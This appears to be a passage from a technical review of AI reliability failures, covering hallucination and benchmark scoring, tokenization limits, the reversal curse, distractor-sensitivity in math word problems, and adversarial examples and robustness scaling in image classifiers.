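Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that many falsehoods don't come from missing knowledge. They wrote 2,925 questions, each giving a short biography that fitted two similar scientists, then a fact that ruled one of them out. Eight model configurations, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, chose the wrong scientist between 2.5 and 37.2 percent of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts on their own.

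The team found similar mistakes in models' answers to 500 questions about everyday life. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, apparently because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6 percent for Gemini to 36.4 percent for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues explain this with a theorem in which a model follows a common association over a rarer, correct one, but they assume that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Their experiments are more persuasive. Together with Calderon and colleagues' finding that leading models often fail to recall facts they have stored, the experiments suggest that missing facts account for only some falsehoods. This also limits how much abstention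 can help, since a model that follows the wrong association may have no sign that it should decline to answer.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, and Kalai and colleagues agree that it has reduced hallucinations. They attribute the remaining hallucinations to how developers measure success. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $c$ of being right, answering earns $c$ points on average and abstaining earns zero. The model therefore scores higher on average by answering whenever $c$ is above zero, even if it is guessing a birthday at random.

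The team examined ten influential tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations. Mohsin and colleagues add that language models used as graders tend to favour longer answers and sometimes mark fluent falsehoods as correct.

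*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later paper by the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), shows how such grading can favour the less trustworthy of two models. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and GPT-5-mini 16 percent, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini gave false answers to 76.8 percent of the questions, compared with 20.8 percent for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of them.

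Evaluations influence models indirectly, because developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their test scores. A method that makes a model more honest but less accurate will therefore appear to make it worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as several Indian entrance exams do and the American SAT once did. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model with a probability $c$ of being right can expect

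$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

from answering. This is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$, so the penalty sets the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile. If $t$ is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80 percent sure can expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points and should answer. One that is 70 percent sure can expect $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ and should abstain. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case where $t$ is zero.

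Penalising wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. They also want mainstream tests to adopt such penalties, because one more specialised hallucination test would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

### Accuracy and hallucination rates in 2026

One of the main measures of the habit is a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. It reports a model's accuracy, which is the percentage of all questions it answers correctly, and its net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, defines as

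$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. A model that gets 90 questions right out of 100, gets 6 wrong and declines 4 has a hallucination rate of 60 percent, although only 6 percent of its responses are false. The SimpleQA figures given earlier for GPT-4.5 and other models are shares of all questions, so they can't be compared with these rates.

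The table gives approximate figures for five models. Some of the rates and all of the shares in the last column are calculated from the published accuracies, net scores and hallucination rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
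| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% |

The first three models were almost equally accurate, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. Google evidently made the model less likely to guess without making it more knowledgeable. A few months earlier, Google had released a model that was more accurate but just as likely to guess. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro beat the previously most accurate model by 14 points, but had the same 88 percent hallucination rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

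Greater knowledge still reduces falsehoods, because it leaves the model fewer questions to guess at. If a model's hallucination rate stayed at 60 percent while its accuracy rose from 50 to 80 percent, its wrong answers would fall from 30 to 12 percent of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy and a lower hallucination rate than its predecessor, and halved its share of wrong answers. The actual improvement may be larger, because Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

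arrowtsx (2026), in *Bigger models are not the way*, listed hallucination rates in June that ranged from 28 percent for GLM-5.2 to 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 36, Claude Fable 5 at 48 and GPT-5.5 at 86. The blog post blames size, because DeepSeek V4 Pro has about twice as many parameters as GLM-5.2. But the two come from different companies that trained them differently, so the comparison can't separate size from training.

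The lowest rates need just as much care, because a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate in September was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model far too small to know much. By December the lowest was 4 percent, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2, run at different settings, had the three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon must have scored no more than 64. It therefore answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, compared with 79 percent for Fable 5.2.

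Which of the two is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose, for illustration, that Carbon's accuracy is 60 percent. It would then be wrong on 1.6 percent of questions. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 leads by 67 to about 58. With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon leads by about 55 to 43.

### Tests of the remedy

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. To reduce hallucinations, they first had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This simple method cut false answers but lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 36 percent for Grok 4. A developer who ranks methods by accuracy would reject it. When they deducted 1 point for each wrong answer, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 43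 to 52 and Grok 4's from 2 to 21.

Stating the scoring rule in each question raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22, even without the consistency check, so a model may already have information about its own uncertainty that it doesn't use unless prompted. By contrast, telling GPT-5-mini to make its best guess raised its false answers from 20.8 to 76.7 percent, while its accuracy rose from 16 to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's.

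Penalising wrong answers helps only as far as a model can judge when it is likely to be wrong. When the penalty rose to 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, even though the question stated the penalty. They were badly overconfident, and would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so good behaviour under a stated penalty may not carry over to ordinary use.

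These experiments changed the instructions given to finished models, so they didn't test whether developers train more honest models when the benchmarks they care about change. Some of those benchmarks have changed. In version 4.0 of its general model ranking, Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent of the total in version 5.0, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5 percent.

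Those weights discourage some guessing. For a model that gets 60 percent of the questions right, gets 10 percent wrong and declines the rest, another guess would raise its combined score only if the guess were at least 65 percent likely to be right. But the remaining 85 percent of the ranking comes from tests of other abilities, so a developer could still gain more by improving those.

Hallucination rates among the top-ranked models fell during 2026, but new grading may not be the cause, because developers also changed much else about their models. Differences between companies also suggest that grading doesn't fully explain hallucination. Right-or-wrong tests were the norm for all of them, yet in June their models' hallucination rates ranged from 28 to 94 percent. Developers could evidently train a more cautious model before the rankings rewarded caution.

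## Failures traced to how language is processed

Language models also fail at tasks that require no outside facts. Counting the r's in "strawberry" requires only the word itself, yet leading models used to get it wrong. Some researchers trace such failures to the form in which a model receives text, and others to its training to predict likely text.

### Tokens and letters

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, modern models use byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts with single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats. In English, "t" and "h" soon become "th", and "th" and "e" become "the". After many thousands of merges, most common words have their own token, while rarer words need several.

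GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). The model receives an identification number for each token, and the number doesn't show which letters the token contains. To count the r's, the model must have learned that "st" has none, "raw" has one and "berry" has two. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) found that GPT-4o often miscounted r's in a test of 7,790 words.

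Tokenization only partly explains why models miscount letters, because models do learn how their tokens are spelled. In *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 single-token words. *CharBench* (2025) found that counting accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred in the word than on how the tokenizer had split the word. A model that answers immediately has to recall the spelling and count at the same time, and counting seems to be the harder part.

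*From Tokens To Agents* says that models failed the strawberry question (how many r's are in "strawberry") "until recently", although they still tokenize text with byte-pair encoding. They may have improved because a reasoning model can write the word out letter by letter, which usually gives each letter its own token, and then count. Some models may also have learned the answer because the question is famous.

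Tokens can hide digits too. Llama-3-8B reads up to three digits as one token, while Phi-3.5-mini reads each digit separately. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested both on addition. Its fitted curves imply that, when no carrying is involved, Llama gets about 99 percent of sums right with three-digit numbers and 91 percent with six-digit ones, while Phi gets 92 and 70 percent. Phi is a smaller model, so tokenization may not explain the difference, but the results show that reading digits separately doesn't guarantee reliable arithmetic.

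Byte-level models have no tokenizer. They process text as bytes, the units in which computers store it. Each ordinary English letter takes one byte, so "strawberry" becomes ten units, one for each letter, instead of three. This means the model has to process several times as many units. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, published in 2024, reduces this extra processing by grouping bytes into longer patches. It matched token-based models of up to 8 billion parameters and did much better on tasks that involve manipulating letters.

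Users of ordinary models can try to get the same effect by putting separators between letters. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) notes that this takes care, because tokenizers often merge a separator with the letter next to it.

### Unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string but also answered 30 for a string of 29. They point out that 30 appears much more often in text than 29. More generally, they argue that a model trained to predict likely text will do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely string, even if the task has only one correct answer.

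They tested this with a simple cipher, rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoding it means finding the most probable output for a given input, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of English. The second factor matters when the model is unsure how to decode the message, but someone who has mastered the cipher can ignore it because only one answer fits.

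Suppose a sentence about building a bridge ends with "their owl", which rot-13 turns into "gurve bjy". An imperfect decoder might rate "owl" as a 50 times better match for "bjy" than "own". But if "own" is 1,000 times more likely in that position, the overall odds will favor "own" by 20 to 1. If the decoder improves until "owl" is a 50,000 times better match, the odds will favor "owl" by 50 to 1, even though the decoder still favors likely text. GPT-4 wrote "own" for "owl" in this sentence, and in another it changed "collaborate with otters" to "collaborate with others".

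In their main experiment, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences of varying probability. Some were ordinary, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Others were grammatical but odd, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The least likely were odd sentences with their words shuffled. The decoding procedure is the same for all of them, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences correctly and only 13 percent of the shuffled ones. When the team asked it to reverse the order of words, it scored 97 percent if the answer was a likely sentence and 53 percent if it was unlikely.

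How often a task is mentioned in web text also matters. GPT-4 sorted 80 percent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often. For lists of numbers, it scored 82 percent in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, which are mentioned about equally often. The gap on word lists is therefore unlikely to arise simply because sorting backwards is harder.

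McCoy and colleagues say only that some versions of these tasks will be harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. Their follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), reports that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, decoded 92 percent of the most likely sentences and 47 percent of the least likely. Both scores are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

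Reasoning training helped more with rare tasks. o1-preview scored 99.9 percent when forming acronyms from the second letters of words and 100 percent when using the first letters as usual, though the second-letter version took far more intermediate tokens. A difference in scores reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i".

A model can write out the correct steps and still give the wrong final answer. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" by moving each letter back three places. Its reasoning was correct, but it answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe", replacing the first word with a real English word.

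In studies from 2026, models were still sensitive to how common the wording was. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) recommends common wording for both prompts and training examples. But the size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested how well six base models judged whether sentences were grammatical. On one construction, rare words lowered accuracy from 87.0 to 72.6 percent when the models had to answer yes or no, but only from 66.6 to 65.0 percent when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence.

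McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that don't rely on probability, such as one that runs Python code. A few lines of code can decode any shift cipher, however strange the message. The model still has to write the program and copy out the result, and it can make errors even when copying. In the inverse scaling contest, models told to repeat a sentence containing a typo often corrected the typo.

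### The reversal curse

Language models also predict later words from earlier ones, not the reverse. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A".

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the experiment. GPT-4 generated names and descriptions, which Berglund and colleagues paired at random so that no model could already have been trained on the facts. Some training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others, about different people, put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". When the researchers then gave the trained models the second half of a fact, the models were no more likely to produce the correct first half than a random one.

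The training loss may explain this failure. Training on a sentence that puts the name before the description raises $P(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$. For a consistent reasoner, $P(\text{name} \mid \text{description})$ would then rise too, by Bayes' rule. But the loss for that sentence doesn't reward predicting the name from the description, and the network has no built-in rule that keeps the two probabilities consistent.

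*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one reversed task, Llama, which was trained to predict the next token, scored zero, while GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks in text, scored about 80 percent. The two models differ in other ways, but training Llama with a modified objective also raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

More data helps with the reversal curse only when it states a fact in both orders. The web does this for famous people, but often not for obscure ones. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that the problem would therefore persist even if a model trained on the entire internet. They propose training on each passage twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Models trained this way did far better than standard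 models on reversal tasks when given the same total computation, and better on ordinary tasks when given the same data.

This is good evidence that the failure comes from the system's design, since the remedy changes what the model has to predict. But the curse does less practical damage than its name suggests. It affects facts a model learned in training, and a model can usually answer in either direction if the sentence is in its prompt, where a search tool can put it. A reasoning model might also list possible composers and check each one in the direction it learned, though that works only if the right composer is on the list.

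### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

Critics often cite school arithmetic as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test of arithmetic word problems, and turned each into a template with replaceable names and numbers. It then tested 25 models on 50 versions of each question.

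In a separate test, math questions included a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
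|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitated steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. They also doubted that more training data would help. They had trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with added detail that required one extra step, and it got slightly better at those but worse at questions that required two. Yet o1-preview scored 94 percent on the questions with two extra steps, compared with 44.8 percent for Phi-3.5-mini, so a better-trained model could evidently handle them.

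The evidence that models do worse when a question's numbers are changed is weak. With only 100 original questions, a model that gets 88 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 80 to 93 percent. An analysis in ICLR Blogposts found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models, while three did worse on the new versions and one did better. The new questions also tended to use larger numbers. In one template, the original total was 62 toys, but the new versions used totals between 100 and 500. For Phi-3.5-mini, the larger numbers in that template would lower its score by an estimated 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone, close to its overall drop of 5.9. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these critics' assumptions, but don't share them.

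*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change in performance. One of them, Phi-2, no longer did worse on the new versions when it wrote a Python function for the computer to run instead of doing the arithmetic itself, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. For two others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the paper found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. Pattern matching may therefore explain the results of some models, but the experiment doesn't support that explanation for all of them.

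The effect of irrelevant clauses is harder to dismiss, since ICLR Blogposts confirmed that they significantly lowered every model's score. But *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 rerun, questions whether the clauses were irrelevant. The original clauses had not been released, so the rerun used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. Across all 945, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as models had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and judged only 117 truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by at most two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

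GPT-4o was the version tested in the original study, so newer training can't explain why it coped. Many of the rejected clauses were ambiguous, such as one saying that a player's three-point baskets had been "confirmed as 2-pointers". But the filter may also have removed fair questions that models tend to get wrong, because a language model selected which clauses to keep. GPT-5.5 kept 12 percent of the clauses, while a second model kept 36 percent. The kiwi question isn't very ambiguous, because a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi.

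Distractors also remain a problem in languages with less training text. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two irrelevant details to school mathematics problems in Bangla lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20 percent. *DAGGER* (2026) found that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points on similar problems, while an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 53.7 to 13.0 percent on one set. The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens.

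More reasoning has also helped leading models handle changes of wording in English, as it did for Gemini 4 Carbon on the mathematical and symbolic tasks in Kelly and colleagues' test.

### Learning from text alone

A more philosophical objection is that none of these repairs gives a model access to what words refer to. A child learns "kiwi" partly by seeing and eating kiwis, but a system trained only on text learns how the word relates to other words. On this view, the system lacks grounding, a connection between its symbols and the world.

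The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their conversation and begins to impersonate one of them. The impersonation works for small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with real bears and sticks. If the objection is right, models will be fluent about familiar situations and unreliable in new ones that depend on how physical things behave.

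In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave several models the rules of invented languages without any examples. They designed the rules so that following familiar word patterns would often produce the wrong output. The models still tended to follow the rules, and some produced translations that exactly matched the answer key, but success varied widely and models still made errors that favored likely-sounding text over the rules. This is strong evidence against the view that models only reproduce which words occur together. Zimmerman and colleagues leave grounding aside, because a system could follow abstract rules without knowing what a bear is.

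The strongest reply on grounding itself is that text carries information about how objects behave, because people write about things they have seen and done. The octopus heard a single conversation, whereas a language model learns from millions of people's accounts of bears, sticks and narrow escapes. Someone who has never seen a bear can learn enough from books to give good advice about one. This doesn't show that a model understands words as people do, but reliability requires only that it has the relevant information and uses it.

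That reply is weaker for things people rarely write down because everyone can see them, such as where each mug stands on a table. Many leading models now train on images as well as text, and some learn from the results of their own actions, so the objection no longer applies to them in its original form. But the models in Kelly and colleagues' test did worst on pictures, so training on images has not been enough to make models reliable about what images show.

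## Failures traced to perception

Pictures contain much that people rarely write down, but learning from them brings its own problems. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice could make an image classifier mislabel an object it had previously identified correctly. Such inputs, called adversarial examples, seldom arise by accident, so most users will never encounter one. They are still a good test of the claim that scaling and more data will make AI systems reliable, because researchers have studied them for more than a decade and measured how much scale reduces the failure.

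Most of these measurements use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still classifies correctly after a program has searched for a change to each one that would make the classifier get it wrong. The program may usually change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinary network that classified 94.78 percent of unaltered pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero.

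### Explanations of adversarial examples

An early explanation rests on simple arithmetic. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each colour value in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. If each value can change by at most $\epsilon$, the total can change by as much as

$$\epsilon m n$$

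where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. Each change is too small to see, but they all push the total in the same direction. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If the weights are all about the same size, noise typically moves the total by only $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the worst possible change is about 55 times as powerful as noise. For a picture 224 pixels square, it is nearly 400 times as powerful.

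That would explain why a classifier can recognize a grainy photograph but fail on one that looks perfect. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that even a very simple classifier has this flaw. Theirs misread 1.6 percent of handwritten 3s and 7s, but 99 percent when the images were altered to mislead it as much as possible. They argued that deep networks share the flaw because engineers design them to behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. A deep network could in principle resist such changes, but ordinary training doesn't push it to do so.

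But the linear account seems too simple for deep networks. Many of them consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and if the account were right, a picture and its altered version should fall on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they fell on different pieces, and that the network's output changed slope more often in the harmful direction than in a random one.

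Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because the photographs in the training data contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label well. Training doesn't favor visible features such as ears and tails over these patterns, since using either lowers the loss. The patterns resemble shortcuts, except that an attacker can reverse them without visibly changing the picture.

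In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered every training picture imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations had been meaningless, the new network should have scored about 10 percent, the rate for guessing. It scored 63.3 percent, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original pictures.

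A stricter version replaced the random choice with a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". A network that relied on what a person could see in the pictures would now have learned the wrong answers and scored close to zero. The new network still got 43.7 percent right.

This is strong evidence that the faint patterns are real and that networks use them. It also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often works on another, since both have probably learned the same patterns. But the patterns can't be the only cause, because Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit them. Where the patterns are the cause, more pictures of the same kind won't help, because the patterns do predict the labels. Different pictures might help. When the team altered the training pictures to keep mainly the features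 that a robust network used, ordinary training produced a much more robust network.

The explanation most favourable to scale is that networks have been too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, start from the rule that fitting $n$ training examples takes about $n$ parameters, just as solving $n$ equations takes $n$ unknowns. But a network can fit its examples and still be steep, meaning that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. They prove that a network with $p$ parameters that fits noisy examples very closely must have a steepness of at least about

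$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in each example. With $n$ parameters the minimum steepness is $\sqrt{d}$, which is large for pictures. To bring it down to a constant, the network needs about $n \times d$ parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compared this count with earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Each digit has 784 pixels, but the digits vary in far fewer independent ways ($d$), perhaps 15 to 150, so under the law a robust network needs roughly 1 million to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 percent at 3 million. For ImageNet, which has 14 million much larger pictures, similar reasoning gives 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The networks that had been trained to be robust on ImageNet had at most about a billion. Bubeck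 and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative", partly because nobody knows the right value of $d$.

The law of robustness gives only a minimum steepness, so a network with enough parameters can still be steep. More data makes the problem harder for a network of fixed size, since ten times as many examples raise the minimum about threefold. Later theorists disagree about how large a network must be. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops an assumption about how the data are spread out and concludes that a number of parameters proportional to the number of training examples, $n$, may be enough. In that case, existing ImageNet networks may already be large enough but lack something else. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension of the original law to the kinds of loss that classifiers commonly use.

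Salvatore and colleagues offer a newer explanation, based on the full range of pictures that a network would confidently call a cat. They generated such pictures from random noise and estimated how many independent directions the pictures varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while photographs of real cats varied in about 10 by the same measure. Most of the generated pictures looked like noise to a person. If the pictures a network calls cats extend in almost every direction, some of them will lie very close to any given photograph of a dog.

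The team tested this idea on 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had narrower categories, though even the most robust had about 250 dimensions per category. This correlation doesn't prove that narrowing the categories would make a network robust. The team also tested CLIP, whose varied training data had made it unusually good with unfamiliar photographs. Images that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and so did images that it matched to a string of gibberish. Variety in the training data evidently had not removed this weakness.

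### Scaling laws for robustness

The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered pictures, either alone or mixed with ordinary ones. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of it to cut a digit classifier's error on altered pictures from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because a program has to search for a harmful change to every picture at every step. A common version takes about nine times as much per step.

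Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 classifiers this way, varying their size and several parts of the recipe. They took the best result at each level of computation, $C$, and found that

$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto C^{0.01}$$

With that exponent, ten times as much computation would raise a score of 60 percent to only about 61.4 percent. Electricity costs rose almost in proportion to computation. The team contrasts this with the much faster gains researchers have seen from ordinary training.

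The exact exponent deserves little weight because the experiments covered only a hundredfold range of computation, and the team failed to reproduce a published result of 63.58 percent, getting 59.92 percent instead. Models that also trained on synthetic images gained more from scale, which suggests that a lack of data was part of the problem.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the network and the number and quality of synthetic pictures across 238 training runs. They fitted formulas modelled on the 2022 scaling law for language models, with an added term for picture quality. Using settings chosen with these formulas, they trained a network that reached a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent, about 3 points above the previous record. Part of the gain came from using computation more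 efficiently. With the same computation as the previous record-holder, a network less than a third of its size did slightly better.

The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent, roughly how well people do. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect training pictures, or about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The team's best network had used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate extends the trend nearly a billionfold and could be badly wrong. But even if it is a thousand times too high, reaching that accuracy at sorting tiny pictures into ten classes would still occupy all those chips for three years. Scale does reduce this failure, but too slowly to be a practical remedy on its own.

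The predicted ceiling is partly due to flaws in the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that their best network got wrong. With some help from GPT-4's answers, they concluded that 727 no longer clearly showed the object named in the label, and some of these clearly showed a different object. Without those 727, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49 percent, still about 17 points below the team's estimate of 96.46 percent for humans. That estimate assumes that people would recognise every picture the network did.

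There has been little sign of a breakthrough since. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, a public ranking. The most robust CIFAR-10 network scored 75.28 percent, less than 2 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' best. But the newest networks on the list date from 2024, so researchers may have lost interest rather than failed.

Bunzel also measured how much accuracy robust networks lose on unaltered pictures. The top one classified 93.6 percent correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary network. On average, robust networks were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, depending on the test. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some loss is to be expected, because a robust network has to give up patterns that are useful in ordinary pictures.

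Scale helps more with distortions that people can see. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on pictures with added noise, overlaid geometric patterns, artistic styles and other changes. They measured how often a change made a model misclassify a picture it had previously got right. On average, this failure rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower for models ten times larger. The two effects overlap, because larger models also tended to have more data.

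The quality of the data mattered too. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3 percent. SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as many images, came close to that rate but did not match it. Six people who classified pictures covered with one of the geometric patterns scored above 93 percent at every pattern strength. But several models became less accurate even when the pattern was faint.

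### Texture and shape

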